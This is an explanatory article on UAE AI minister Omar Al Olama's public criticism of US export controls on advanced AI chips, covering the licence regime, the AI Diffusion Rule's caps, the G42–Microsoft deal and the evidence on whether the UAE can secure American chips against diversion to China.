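# Omar Al Olama's criticism of US chip export limits on the UAE

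## The US chip limits and the minister who spoke about them

Omar Sultan Al Olama has been the United Arab Emirates' minister for artificial intelligence since October 2017, when it became the first country to create such a post. From 2023 the United States required a licence for sales of the most advanced AI chips to the UAE, and in January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration added a plan to cap how many the country could import. Al Olama accepted the worry behind these limits, that China would get the chips or the use of them, but he objected to Washington grouping the UAE with its neighbours and insisted that his country was a partner the Americans could trust. The limits did not last, and Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported for Reuters that in July the Trump administration had moved the UAE into a group of NATO members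 and other allies and dropped the licence requirement for its government and for approved companies.

### Why Washington controls AI chips

An AI chip is a processor, such as Nvidia's H100, that does the vast number of simple calculations needed to train an AI model and run it for users. One chip alone is of little use, so developers link tens of thousands of them. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, by scholars who visited the country in late 2024 for the Washington think tank CSIS, says the company xAI reportedly raised $6 billion in November 2024 to buy 100,000 H100s for a single supercomputer. The chips' combined computing power, or compute, limits how large a model their owner can train and how many people can use it at once.

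American firms dominate the export of these chips, which gives the US government power over who can buy them. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, has used that power to keep the best chips out of China.

There are two ways around such a control. One is diversion, where a buyer in a third country imports the chips lawfully and passes them on to someone barred from having them. The other is remote access, where a Chinese company rents time on chips in a foreign data centre and uses them over a network. Because the chips never move, an inspector could detect remote access only by checking the data centre's customers, not by counting chips. BIS was slow to write a rule aimed specifically at remote access. In November 2026 it introduced a licence requirement for chips going to data centres that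 supply significant compute to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The licence requirement of 2023

US chip controls first covered the UAE in 2023, when BIS extended them beyond China to several other countries, including Saudi Arabia. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) attributes the extension to US officials' fear that Chinese institutions were using cloud services overseas, or building data centres under shell companies in places that could still import chips freely. The Gulf states wanted a lot of compute and had close ties to China.

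BIS applied the chip requirement to three of its existing country groups, which determine how strictly it treats exports to each place. The UAE was in one of them, D:4, which BIS keeps for destinations of concern over missile technology. Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Yemen were also in D:4. A country in that group was exempt if it also belonged to one of two favoured groups, A:5 and A:6, but the UAE belonged to neither, so the requirement applied to it.

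An export licence is permission that the seller must get before shipping. Requiring one does not ban sales, but it lets the government delay them and set conditions. According to the Carnegie Endowment, approvals for the UAE came only after months of talks. By the end of those talks, the Abu Dhabi AI group G42 had given up its holdings in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in the group in April 2024. In late 2024, the US government reportedly approved licences for H100 chips at a Microsoft-operated site in the UAE.

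Emirati officials told visiting CSIS scholars that the American rules were clear enough for individual companies, but that they had no road map for moving the country itself into a better group. One official said the government would hesitate to cut more ties with China until it had one. American officials had concluded that negotiating country by country and deal by deal was too cumbersome to repeat across the world.

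### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued their replacement, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Exporters had until 15 May to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so its caps never applied. Most of the argument about the Gulf and AI chips was still about those caps.

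BIS now required a licence for the most powerful AI chips everywhere in the world, but eased or tightened the requirement by country, in three tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies from these countries could buy the chips for use there with almost no restriction. Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, and BIS would refuse them licences by default. Tier 2 was everywhere else, including the UAE, Yemen, Israel, India, Switzerland and Poland.

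BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) capped a Tier 2 country's total compute imports at 790,000,000 TPP. TPP, or total processing performance, is the number of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of a little over 15,800, so the cap was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, which news coverage reported as 50,000 chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* puts it at 49,901.

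The cap was a total for 2025 to 2027 and did not renew each year. BIS would approve licences by default until a country reached its cap, then refuse them. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count towards it. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) points out that weaker models below the control threshold, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count either. Because the cap was measured in performance, it covered fewer chips with each new generation. CSIS calculates that it covered about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,000 of its GB300s.

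There were several ways to import chips without using up the cap, or to raise it.

| Route into a Tier 2 country | Limit in TPP | Limit in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licences, whole country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | about 50,000 |
| The same, after an agreement with the US government | 1.58 billion | about 100,000 |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
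| National Validated End User, per company and country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | about 100,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5.06 billion | about 320,000 |
| Universal Validated End User | no fixed figure | 7% of the company's own compute in any one country |

The small-order exception let a university or hospital buy chips up to the limit without a licence. BIS counted purchases by the ultimate parent company, so a large buyer could not split an order among its subsidiaries. The new rule tightened controls for most of Tier 2, but it loosened them for small Emirati orders, because buyers in the UAE had needed a licence for any controlled chip since 2023.

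A Validated End User is a company that BIS has vetted in advance to receive chips without a licence for each shipment. Universal status was open only to companies from Tier 1 countries, which in practice meant the big American cloud providers. One approval let them build almost anywhere outside Tier 3 if they kept at least 75% of their controlled compute in Tier 1 and no more than 7% in any single country outside it. American companies also had to keep half of their controlled compute in the United States.

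National status was for companies such as G42. It covered one country at a time, up to the fixed amounts in the table. Applicants had to remove Chinese-made advanced chips and networking gear from their supply chains, report joint ventures with Chinese firms, and give BIS a list of their customers. They also had to show how they would prove that the chips were still in the country, for example by timing signals to secure servers nearby.

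### The Biden administration's reasons

The first danger the administration named was the misuse of advanced AI. The preamble to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Tier 1 was for places with "robust technology protection regimes" whose technology sectors were consistent with American security and foreign policy interests. In other places, caps and vetting were meant to stop smuggling and close loopholes while leaving foreign governments, hospitals and local businesses enough compute.

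The rule's second aim had less to do with leaks. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries. The administration thought the American lead in AI was short. According to Defense One (2025), a senior White House official told reporters that estimates put American models six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones.

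The US government did not explain why it placed each country in its tier. In CSIS's reading, the UAE and Saudi Arabia were in Tier 2 because they remained outside the Western intelligence-sharing circle, despite all their investment in AI.

How to weigh the Emirati complaint depends on which of the two aims is in question. A government can answer a worry about leaks with audits, customer checks and a good record, but these don't address a preference about location. Under the rule, even a fully vetted company needed separate permission to train a model above the frontier threshold (10^26 computing operations) outside Tier 1. An Emirati data centre with perfect security would have faced that restriction like any other in Tier 2. The trustworthiness Al Olama offered therefore addressed only part of the Biden administration's concerns.

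### What the cap would have meant for Microsoft's data centres

The practical effect is easier to see with a real project. G42 and its data-centre company Khazna were building three sites in the UAE for Microsoft, of 30, 30 and 100 megawatts. From conversations with executives of both firms, CSIS gives their size as roughly 15,000, 15,000 and 50,000 to 60,000 H100s. (The think tank calls the total "nearly 100,000", but its own figures add up to between 80,000 and 90,000.)

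If Microsoft had imported all of these chips from 2025 onwards under ordinary licences, the two smaller sites would have used 30,000 of the country's cap of 50,000 H100s, leaving 20,000 for a third site that needed at least 50,000. The project would have exceeded the cap by 30,000 to 40,000, and other Emirati buyers could have placed only small orders until 2028. An agreement between the two governments would have doubled the cap, which would have been enough for all three sites with 10,000 to 20,000 to spare.

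If Microsoft had Universal Validated End User status, the 50,000-chip country cap would not have applied to its chips, because BIS counted only licensed exports towards the cap and a validated company's chips needed no licence. Microsoft would instead have needed about 1.1 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents worldwide for 80,000 to 90,000 H100s to be no more than 7% of its compute. The White House expected the 7% allowance to come to hundreds of thousands of chips for companies with this status. If that was right for Microsoft, the three sites would have fitted comfortably within the allowance.

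However, if someone other than the owner ran the chips, the operator also needed universal status, which G42 could not get because it was an Emirati company. Microsoft would have had to run the chips itself.

G42 could have applied for national status, and CSIS thought the UAE was well placed to obtain it after the long Microsoft negotiations. That would have allowed the company about 320,000 H100-equivalents of its own by 2027, on top of Microsoft's and outside the country cap. G42 wanted far more. It told the CSIS visitors that it was seeking 10 to 100 times the capacity in its Microsoft agreement, and even ten times would be 800,000 or more. So the 50,000 figure, which got most of the attention, was probably not the limit that would have mattered. The rule restricted Emirati ownership of AI infrastructure more than its presence in the country, because an American company could have kept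 building in the UAE as its worldwide stock grew, whereas an Emirati company would have reached a fixed ceiling.

### Al Olama's office and who did the negotiating

Al Olama was 27 when Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, appointed him. His full title since July 2020 has been Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications, and he has also been director general of the Prime Minister's Office since 2023. He holds several other posts in Dubai, including chair of the Chamber of Digital Economy. His portfolio is broad but domestic, and does not include national security, relations with Washington, or the Abu Dhabi companies that were trying to buy the chips.

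Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan is the UAE's national security adviser, chairs G42 and heads MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that invests in AI. He met repeatedly with the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. The ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, rather than Al Olama, handled the Emirati side of the chip talks in Washington. His embassy also helped to arrange the CSIS scholars' meetings with officials and executives in the UAE.

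Al Olama's role was largely to make the case in public. Because he spoke as a serving minister, his statements can fairly be read as the position the government wanted Americans to hear. They are much weaker evidence of what Sheikh Tahnoon and Al Otaiba were offering in private.

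## What Al Olama said about the limits

Nearly all of Al Olama's recorded remarks on the chip limits date from the spring and summer of 2024, when the UAE faced the 2023 licence requirement but no cap on its imports. He could have objected to the controls' purpose of keeping advanced chips away from China, to the group of countries in which Washington had put the UAE, or to how the controls were administered, such as slow licence decisions and changing conditions.

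These complaints call for different remedies. A government that rejects the purpose of the controls wants them abolished. One that objects to its classification wants to move to a better group, and may be happy for the controls to keep applying to everyone else. One that objects to how the controls are administered might accept a bad group if licences came quickly. Al Olama accepted the purpose but objected to the UAE's classification, and he said very little about administration.

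### The Microsoft "marriage"

On 19 April 2024, four days after Microsoft announced its investment in G42, Al Olama spoke at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The event, *UAE AI Minister Omar Al Olama on artificial intelligence* (2024), was a public conversation with Steven Overly, who hosts a technology podcast for Politico.

Al Olama compared the deal to a "marriage". He argued that a company of Microsoft's size, with the US government behind it, would not have invested without reassurance that the two sides shared a culture and "moral, strategic grounds", according to the Atlantic Council's write-up. The investment is some evidence for his claim, because the two governments had held talks over the deal. However, Microsoft also stood to make money from it. The terms required G42 to drop its Chinese hardware suppliers, so if the two firms agreed about China by April 2024, that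 was at least partly because G42 had agreed to change.

He was less forthcoming when asked whether the UAE had now sided with the United States against China. He said AI could not be a zero-sum game and that leaving any party out of the global conversation was harmful, because the technology could "go sideways". He pointed out that adversaries had talked to each other about nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

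The Cold War adversaries in his comparison discussed the dangers of nuclear weapons without sharing the technology. A government could likewise favour talks with China about AI safety while denying it American processors. What he said was therefore compatible with the US controls, but he didn't answer the question he had been asked.

### Three interviews in a week

By June 2024, Al Olama was much more willing to take a side. Washington was reportedly slowing exports of AI chips to the Middle East. He gave interviews to Bloomberg Television, the news agency AFP and CNN in the week of the AI Retreat, a meeting of officials and executives in Dubai on 11 June.

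According to Benzinga's account of his Bloomberg interview, Al Olama accepted that the US worry about advanced chips reaching China was valid and spoke of the geopolitical challenges the UAE faces because of its location.

He had a point about location, since the licence requirement also covered other countries in the region. But some of the American suspicion was about the UAE itself. In January 2024 a congressional committee had called on the Commerce Department to investigate G42's links to Chinese military companies and intelligence services, as Gunia reported for CNN in *Oil-rich Abu Dhabi wants to be an AI leader*. G42 denied having any such links.

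Al Olama objected most clearly to the classification in the AFP interview. When Harris (2024), in *'Selective' UAE courting US, not China, on AI*, raised the reported slowdown in exports to the region, Al Olama answered that the UAE would "love to not be put in a bucket with other countries". He added that he was hopeful about finding a solution that would meet everyone's requirements.

This was mild criticism of the United States. He didn't name the other countries or mention D:4, the BIS country group that included the UAE. Since the question was about the region, he probably meant the American habit of treating the Middle East as one place, which took legal form for the UAE in D:4. Washington could have met his request without getting rid of its country buckets, by moving the UAE and leaving Saudi Arabia where it was.

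In the same interview he offered a concession in return, which was to give the United States a say in the UAE's partnerships with third countries. He said the UAE needed to be "selective" about its AI partners and that he expected "complete alignment" with the United States in that field. He foresaw many discussions about which Emirati dealings with other players Washington was comfortable with. Two months earlier he had avoided saying anything like this.

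### The F-16 argument

CNN's *Connect the World* (2024) broadcast the third interview on 14 June, in which Al Olama gave his fullest argument for trusting the UAE. He told the presenter, Becky Anderson, that the UAE and the United States had been strategic partners for more than 50 years, and that the UAE had safeguarded the very sensitive technology the United States had transferred to it in that time, including F-16 fighter jets. He saw nothing to fear given that record, and attributed the "technology specific fear" among certain policymakers to AI being new. He said the UAE was ready to work to remain America's "most reliable partner".

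The UAE's record of looking after its F-16s is decent evidence that it would not pass chips on to China. It is much weaker evidence that the UAE would keep Chinese users out of its data centres, because Chinese companies can rent AI chips and use them over the internet, which is not possible with jets.

Anderson then asked whether American lawmakers had legitimate concerns about sensitive technology being transferred to China. Al Olama didn't say yes or no. He replied that some things could not be controlled even in the United States, such as people getting around an AI system's safeguards to create a biological weapon, and that countries would have to tackle that danger together.

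His reply was an odd answer to a question about China, but the US government also took the danger he chose seriously. Seven months later, BIS listed the risk that AI could help with weapons of mass destruction among its reasons for the AI Diffusion Rule. Al Olama wanted more countries to work on the problem together, while BIS wanted to limit how much compute most countries could buy.

He also told Anderson that the UAE wanted to make advanced semiconductors as well as buy them. He saw "absolutely no reason" why the country should not be a key partner of the United States in hardware, citing its political stability, talent, energy supply and position as an exporter. When she compared the plan to Taiwan, he said nobody would replace anyone, because demand was growing so fast that the world needed more capacity. He had told AFP of the same ambition, adding that the partners might come from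 "Europe or the US", but did not mention China.

### "You need to choose sides"

Gunia's article, also from mid-2024, drew on a separate video interview. When she asked about the risk to American technology in the UAE, Al Olama said he really didn't think there was any, especially since so much cutting-edge American technology was already there. This was his strongest assurance, but it committed his government to less than his others did, because he added that he was speaking in a personal capacity, not as a government official.

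Al Olama said the United States "does not shy away" from telling countries that on this technology "you need to choose sides". He did not complain about this pressure. He said the UAE wanted to be at the frontier, so it worked with the partners who were there and would "play by the rules that are set by the market leaders".

Al Olama called the American worry valid in one interview and saw no risk in another. The two statements are consistent if he thought the worry was reasonable about the Middle East in general but mistaken about the UAE. He never made that argument explicitly, but it would explain most of what he said.

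The evidence that Al Olama accepted the purpose of the controls is good but not overwhelming. He conceded the point explicitly only to Bloomberg. His promise to AFP of "complete alignment" and his willingness to follow American rules also support it, but the answer he gave when Anderson asked him directly does not support it.

Al Olama had also accepted only part of what Washington later wanted. In June 2024 the argument was about leaks to China. The Biden administration's preference about where frontier models were trained became part of the chip rules only in January 2025. Al Olama had not endorsed that aim, which would have been hard to reconcile with his hopes of making the UAE a global centre of AI.

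None of Al Olama's known remarks criticises the waiting times for licences, the conditions attached to them or how often the rules changed. Harris's question about slowing exports gave him an opportunity to complain that licences took too long or that delays were holding up Emirati data centres, but he talked about the bucket instead. The closest he came to discussing how the limits were administered was to hope for a solution that suited all parties.

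### What other Emirati officials told CSIS

Other Emirati officials made those complaints privately, in anonymous interviews with CSIS scholars in late 2024. Nothing connects Al Olama with the interviews. The CSIS study does quote him by name, but from public remarks he made in June 2024.

These officials agreed with his public line on the purpose of the controls. One of them said the United States could not be expected to "shoot itself in the foot" over AI, and had a right to restrict a technology that would strengthen armies and intelligence services. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said publicly that October that he understood why a country that had invented a technology would want to keep its edge until it knew how to prevent misuse.

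One UAE official was blunter than Al Olama about the country's classification, calling it unfair that the UAE was in country group D:4, "grouped with our crazy neighbors", when it had cooperated with the United States on other sensitive technology. The official cited space and nuclear power as examples, rather than the fighter jets Al Olama had mentioned. The UAE's space centre is to provide an airlock for NASA's planned lunar station, and in 2009 the two countries signed a 123 Agreement, which US law requires before major nuclear exports.

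The nuclear example supports the Emirati case better because the United States agreed on terms with the UAE in particular for a dangerous technology, without waiting for the rest of the region to become trustworthy. But American trust came with legal conditions, so the example is a better argument for a negotiated exception than for free access to chips.

The officials went furthest beyond Al Olama in criticising how the controls were run. They objected to the lack of a road map to a better group, and one said that constantly changing requirements made real cooperation nearly impossible: "as a partner we need stability". Another said that each new American administration brought a new strategy towards China, which left countries like the UAE unsure how to deal with either power. They thought the new Validated End User scheme for data centres was a promising step towards predictable rules,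 but they said this before the AI Diffusion Rule built on the scheme and set fixed limits for companies such as G42.

A G42 executive told the scholars that compliance cost too much and that the company was losing customers to competitors without such strict controls. He wanted Washington to standardise the requirements, not drop them, and to apply them to companies around the world so that G42's competitors would bear the same costs.

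The delays also hurt the US diplomatically. A senior Microsoft representative said Huawei was using the slow American approvals "to the extreme" to win Emirati officials back, and an official at the UAE's foreign ministry described heavy Chinese pressure. Both had an interest in telling American visitors this, since the obvious remedy was for Washington to approve the chips faster. Still, this is a stronger practical argument than the objection to putting countries in buckets, because a company that needs chips for a data centre may have to buy them from someone else, while a country can put up with an insulting category for years.

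### After the AI Diffusion Rule

Al Olama's recorded objection predates the 50,000-chip cap that dominated the later argument. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule seven months after his interviews in Dubai and began to rescind it on 13 May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Searches of his English and Arabic remarks from those months found no statement about the rule. The searches missed some occasions, including President Trump's visit to the UAE in May, so Al Olama may have commented on it. His recorded objection is to the older grouping, so it would be wrong to quote the "bucket" remark as his verdict on Tier 2 or the cap.

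Al Olama had at least one good opportunity to raise the chip limits, on 21 April 2025, when he opened the AI Retreat in Dubai with a speech on the next decade of AI. Companies were due to start complying less than four weeks later, and the limits were about the largest obstacle to the UAE's AI plans. Economy Middle East's *Dubai AI Week* reports that he named "acceleration" as the country's ethos and called for "frictionless" AI, but its account of the speech doesn't mention the limits.

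Al Olama's only known remark from that spring that bears on the limits is about the UAE's standing. The White House had just announced an Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and G42 was hoping that better access to chips would follow. Al Olama said joint ventures between Emirati and American firms made the UAE a "preferred partner", according to Profit by Pakistan Today's *UAE eyes access to US chips after $1.4 trillion investment pledge*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. "We're not just another player anymore," he said. Xiao, rather than Al Olama, talked about the chips themselves, and claimed "very good and tangible progress" towards getting them.

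In 2024 Al Olama had asked the Americans not to lump the UAE in with other countries, citing its record of protecting American technology. Now he claimed that its investments had already set it apart. His earlier argument was more relevant to whether chips would leak, because joint ventures give both countries a reason to stay on good terms but don't show who is using a data centre.

On 6 July 2026, he told a United Nations meeting on AI governance in Geneva that AI had to be accessible to "the many ... not just the few" to avoid becoming tyrannical, and that its infrastructure had to be spread throughout the world. The National's *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN* (2026) does not mention US export controls, so the speech is not evidence of a new objection to them. Taken at face value, though, the principle goes well beyond his 2024 request for better treatment for one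 country.

Four days later, BIS moved the UAE from country group D:4 to A:5, which it treats far more favourably, the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reported. Al Bayan's *عمر العلماء* (2026), an article in the Dubai newspaper on 11 July, gives his response in Arabic. He called the decision an important achievement that confirmed the UAE was a "trusted strategic partner", and said wider access to American technology would open up cooperation in advanced computing and semiconductors. He credited long-term investment in digital infrastructure, skills and regulation. In Al Bayan's account, he did not mention China or the Chinese partnerships that G42 had given up.

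## Is the UAE a trustworthy place for American chips?

Al Olama never set out a formal argument for trusting the UAE, but his remarks and those of other Emiratis add up to one. It has four premises:

1. The UAE is aligned with the United States on AI.
2. It has removed Chinese technology from its AI sector.
3. Its data centres can keep American chips and AI models out of Chinese hands.
4. American companies are so involved in those data centres that their presence is a guarantee.

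Al Olama stated the premise about alignment outright. He implied the one about American companies when he called the Microsoft deal a "marriage" and remarked on how much American technology was already in the country. On security, he vouched for the UAE's general record but named no safeguards at data centres. Most of the detail on security and Chinese equipment comes from G42, Microsoft and the officials who spoke anonymously to CSIS. The UAE government paid travel costs for some members of the CSIS delegation but had no say in what they wrote.

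### Is the UAE aligned with the United States on AI?

In 2024 the Biden administration named the UAE a Major Defense Partner, which meant more joint exercises and other military cooperation. That September the two governments also agreed to cooperate on AI. American officials presumably knew far more about Emirati dealings with China than outside critics did, so these decisions, along with the older space and nuclear agreements, are good evidence that the relationship is close, but weaker evidence that it is exclusive.

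In July 2024, only months before the designation, the Emirati and Chinese air forces trained together in Xinjiang, in western China. CSIS warns that the exercise may have given the Chinese military intelligence about Western combat aircraft. Whether it did depends on which aircraft the UAE sent. The exercise is still awkward for Al Olama, who had cited the F-16 as proof of Emirati care a month earlier, because a country can take good care of its jets and still let a rival observe them in flight.

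The UAE's trade with China is a weaker objection. China is the UAE's largest trading partner, and the Emirati government put their non-oil trade at $82 billion in 2023, up 34% from 2021. But China is also the largest trading partner of Australia and Japan, and both were in Tier 1.

Cooperation with China on AI itself would matter more. The UAE's president visited Beijing at the end of May 2024 and reportedly discussed such cooperation, which two Republican committee chairmen complained about in a letter (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). About two weeks later, Al Olama predicted "complete alignment" with the United States. In February 2025, 140 senior Emirati officials visited China to discuss investment, including in emerging technologies, according to *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy* (Adamson, 2025). Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund that owns part of G42, also sent representatives.

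Emirati officials answered that they had never promised a complete break with China. One told CSIS that decoupling was right for sensitive technology, in "that isolated part of our economy". Another called complete decoupling "anathema". This position is reasonable, and the United States does much the same when it restricts some technologies but keeps trading in everything else.

However, officials repeatedly told CSIS that they were willing to drop Chinese AI because they thought American technology was ahead. If that is their reason, the alignment may last only as long as the American lead. In January 2025, CSIS thought the lead was safer in chips than in models because export controls made it hard for China to mass-produce advanced chips.

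### Has it removed Chinese technology?

G42 used to depend heavily on China. Huawei supplied its technology infrastructure, and in November 2023 The New York Times reported that Biden officials were pressing G42 to cut such ties, according to Fortune (2023). When a congressional committee criticized these ties in January 2024, G42 replied that partnering with Chinese companies was standard practice for global technology firms, Space War reported.

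By then G42 had begun to end its ties to Chinese companies. A G42 representative told CSIS that in November 2023 the company had sold its stakes in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and in xFusion and Honor, both once part of Huawei. The next month its chief executive, Peng Xiao, announced that G42 would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," he said. In February 2024 G42's $10 billion investment arm, 42X Fund, said it had sold all its investments in China.

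G42 also told CSIS that it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion. The true cost was lower, because one of its representatives admitted that much of the equipment had already lost a lot of its value. But Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers strip out and discard Huawei equipment, so the claim doesn't rest on G42's word alone. (Microsoft was hardly neutral, of course.)

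In July 2024 Bloomberg (2024) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that an Abu Dhabi investment company called Lunate had taken over management of the fund 42X, which had stakes in units of ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. Sheikh Tahnoon oversees both Lunate and G42. The report seems to conflict with the fund's statement five months earlier that it had sold everything. It is unclear exactly what G42 had promised Washington about its Chinese assets, so the transfer may have met the literal terms of the deal, but CSIS considered it more a reorganisation than a real divestment.

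A minority stake in ByteDance does not give anyone in China access to an Emirati data centre. The transfer matters more because it is evidence of how the Emirati side keeps promises, and because G42's chairman still oversaw investments in Chinese companies that could use American chips.

The business that Huawei still does with e&, the UAE's state-owned telecoms company, is more worrying for the security of the chips. The two launched a cloud computing platform for 5G networks in 2022, a few months after e& launched a similar one with Microsoft. In February 2024, the month of 42X's announcement, e& signed a new agreement with Huawei on energy-efficient networks, including data centres. As of 2021, e& also owned 40% of Khazna, the company building Microsoft's data centres in the UAE. The premise is therefore much better supported for G42 than for the country, though none of this shows that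 Huawei equipment is in the same room as American chips.

The most damaging report about G42 concerns the period before its break with China. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached Huawei, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. Two sources told the Financial Times that China had used the technology to upgrade its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. It included software to optimise the missiles' flight. It was unclear whether G42 knew about the military use, and the UAE may not have broken any law.

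FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025) urged the Trump administration to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE, but it calls the report unconfirmed. If the report is true, the Biden administration had this intelligence when it backed the Microsoft deal two years later, so officials either discounted it or believed the new terms dealt with the risk.

### Can the UAE secure the chips?

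A third risk, besides diversion of the chips and remote access to them, is the theft of model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own chips without paying to train it.

| Risk | What China would gain | G42's main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | The chips themselves | Guarded sites, inspections, record-keeping |
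| Remote access | Computing time | Customer checks, monitoring of compute use |
| Theft of weights | A finished AI model | Encryption, separate systems, staff screening, Western hardware |

Scholars from CSIS toured a 21-megawatt data centre that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft, and G42 showed them documents listing its controls. The listed controls included more than 100 that G42 had voluntarily adopted from a US government security catalogue, and special scrutiny of customers who train frontier models. The scholars could not fully verify the controls but found them plausible and typical of the industry. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) adds that G42 keeps the computing systems physically separate from cameras and cooling equipment, so that an attacker cannot get in through a weak spot in either. It also reports that G42 does not let Chinese nationals work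 at the sites.

Diversion is the easiest of the three to prevent at a site like this, because a large data centre has a known address and an inspector can count its chips. The evidence of smuggling through the UAE is also thin. A source told Reuters in February 2025 that organised smugglers were moving AI chips to China from countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. In that account, the source gave no figure for the UAE and did not implicate G42.

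Later American prosecutions suggest that the danger lies less with a company like G42 than with obscure importers, which G42's controls do nothing about. Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, describes four cases that prosecutors filed between November 2025 and October 2026. In all of them, a front company bought the hardware legally, the paperwork named a buyer who never received it, and a broker in Southeast Asia sent it on to China. The cases cannot clear the UAE, since they cover only the smugglers who got caught.

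The Emirati government would have to deal with them itself. In *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation*, Hussain (2026) points out that the UAE has the Gulf's only export control system for dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. He suggests adding location trackers to the chips under a formal agreement between the US and the UAE. Trackers would help catch diversion but not remote access.

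G42's customer checks are the main defence against remote access. G42 also monitors its data centres for changes in compute use that might mean a customer is building a dangerously large model. This monitoring could plausibly catch a big training run, but a Chinese company renting a moderate number of chips through a front company would be much harder to spot. CSIS doubted that existing security frameworks covered customer checks and compute monitoring well enough.

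The UAE's aim of protecting Emirati data from American and Chinese laws that reach across borders may make this harder. Core42, G42's cloud company, encrypts customers' data on Microsoft's Azure cloud so that foreign governments that obtain it cannot read it. The same encryption would presumably limit what an American inspector could learn about how a customer was using the chips, leaving the customer's identity and the amount of compute as the main clues.

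CSIS's greatest doubt was about attacks by states. Commercial data centres mostly protect against criminals and breaches of privacy, not a determined foreign intelligence service. Its scholars cited an analysis by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights required much better security than any AI company or cloud provider had at the time, in the United States or the UAE. The problem is serious, but an American data centre with the same controls would have it too.

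The particular risk in the UAE is that hosting model weights there gives attackers another target, in a country where Chinese technology companies are well established. Microsoft (2025) says that by November 2025 it was already using its chips in the UAE to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Does Microsoft's presence guarantee good behaviour?

The April 2024 deal between Microsoft and G42 was supposed to address many of these risks by contract. Microsoft (2024) announced it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential infrastructure to Azure. The companies also promised to support a $1 billion fund for developers in the UAE and the wider region.

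The security terms are in an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement which, despite its name, is a contract between the two companies, written in close consultation with both governments. It covers cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and customer checks, and Microsoft says it meets or exceeds American standards in each area. The deal reportedly also requires G42 to get Microsoft's permission before sharing the technology with other governments or armed forces.

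If G42 breached the agreement, Microsoft could take it to arbitration in Britain and seek financial penalties, possibly including the seizure of assets in several countries, according to AGSI's *AI, Advanced Technology the Focus of Tahnoun Visit*. This gives the agreement more force than a ministerial promise. But Microsoft would have to choose to act against a partner in which it owns shares, in a country where it plans to spend $15.2 billion between 2023 and 2029. Yet if it ignored a breach and Washington found out, it could lose its export licences, which would hurt it far more than a quarrel with G42.

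The White House liked the deal mainly because it offered an alternative to Huawei. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called working with Microsoft instead of Huawei "generally a positive development". The administration wanted trusted digital infrastructure in countries where the United States had a strong military or economic presence. It judged Microsoft to be better than Huawei, which is much easier to argue than that Microsoft's presence made the UAE safe.

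Congress was divided. Mike Gallagher, the Republican who had led the attack on G42 in January 2024, welcomed the Microsoft deal after he left office and said, "America needs the UAE on our team." But on 10 July 2024 two other Republican chairmen, Michael McCaul of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and John Moolenaar of the select committee on China, sent Jake Sullivan a list of objections.

McCaul and Moolenaar accepted that Microsoft would restrict transfers of sensitive technology to G42 in the deal's first phase. They were worried about the second phase because it would involve export-restricted chips and model weights, as The Japan Times (2024) reported, and they wanted much stronger safeguards for it. They also asked for a formal intelligence assessment of G42's ties to the Chinese Communist Party and military before any technology transfer. They said that G42 and its affiliates still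 had active ties to Chinese-linked entities, including some working to evade American sanctions and export controls.

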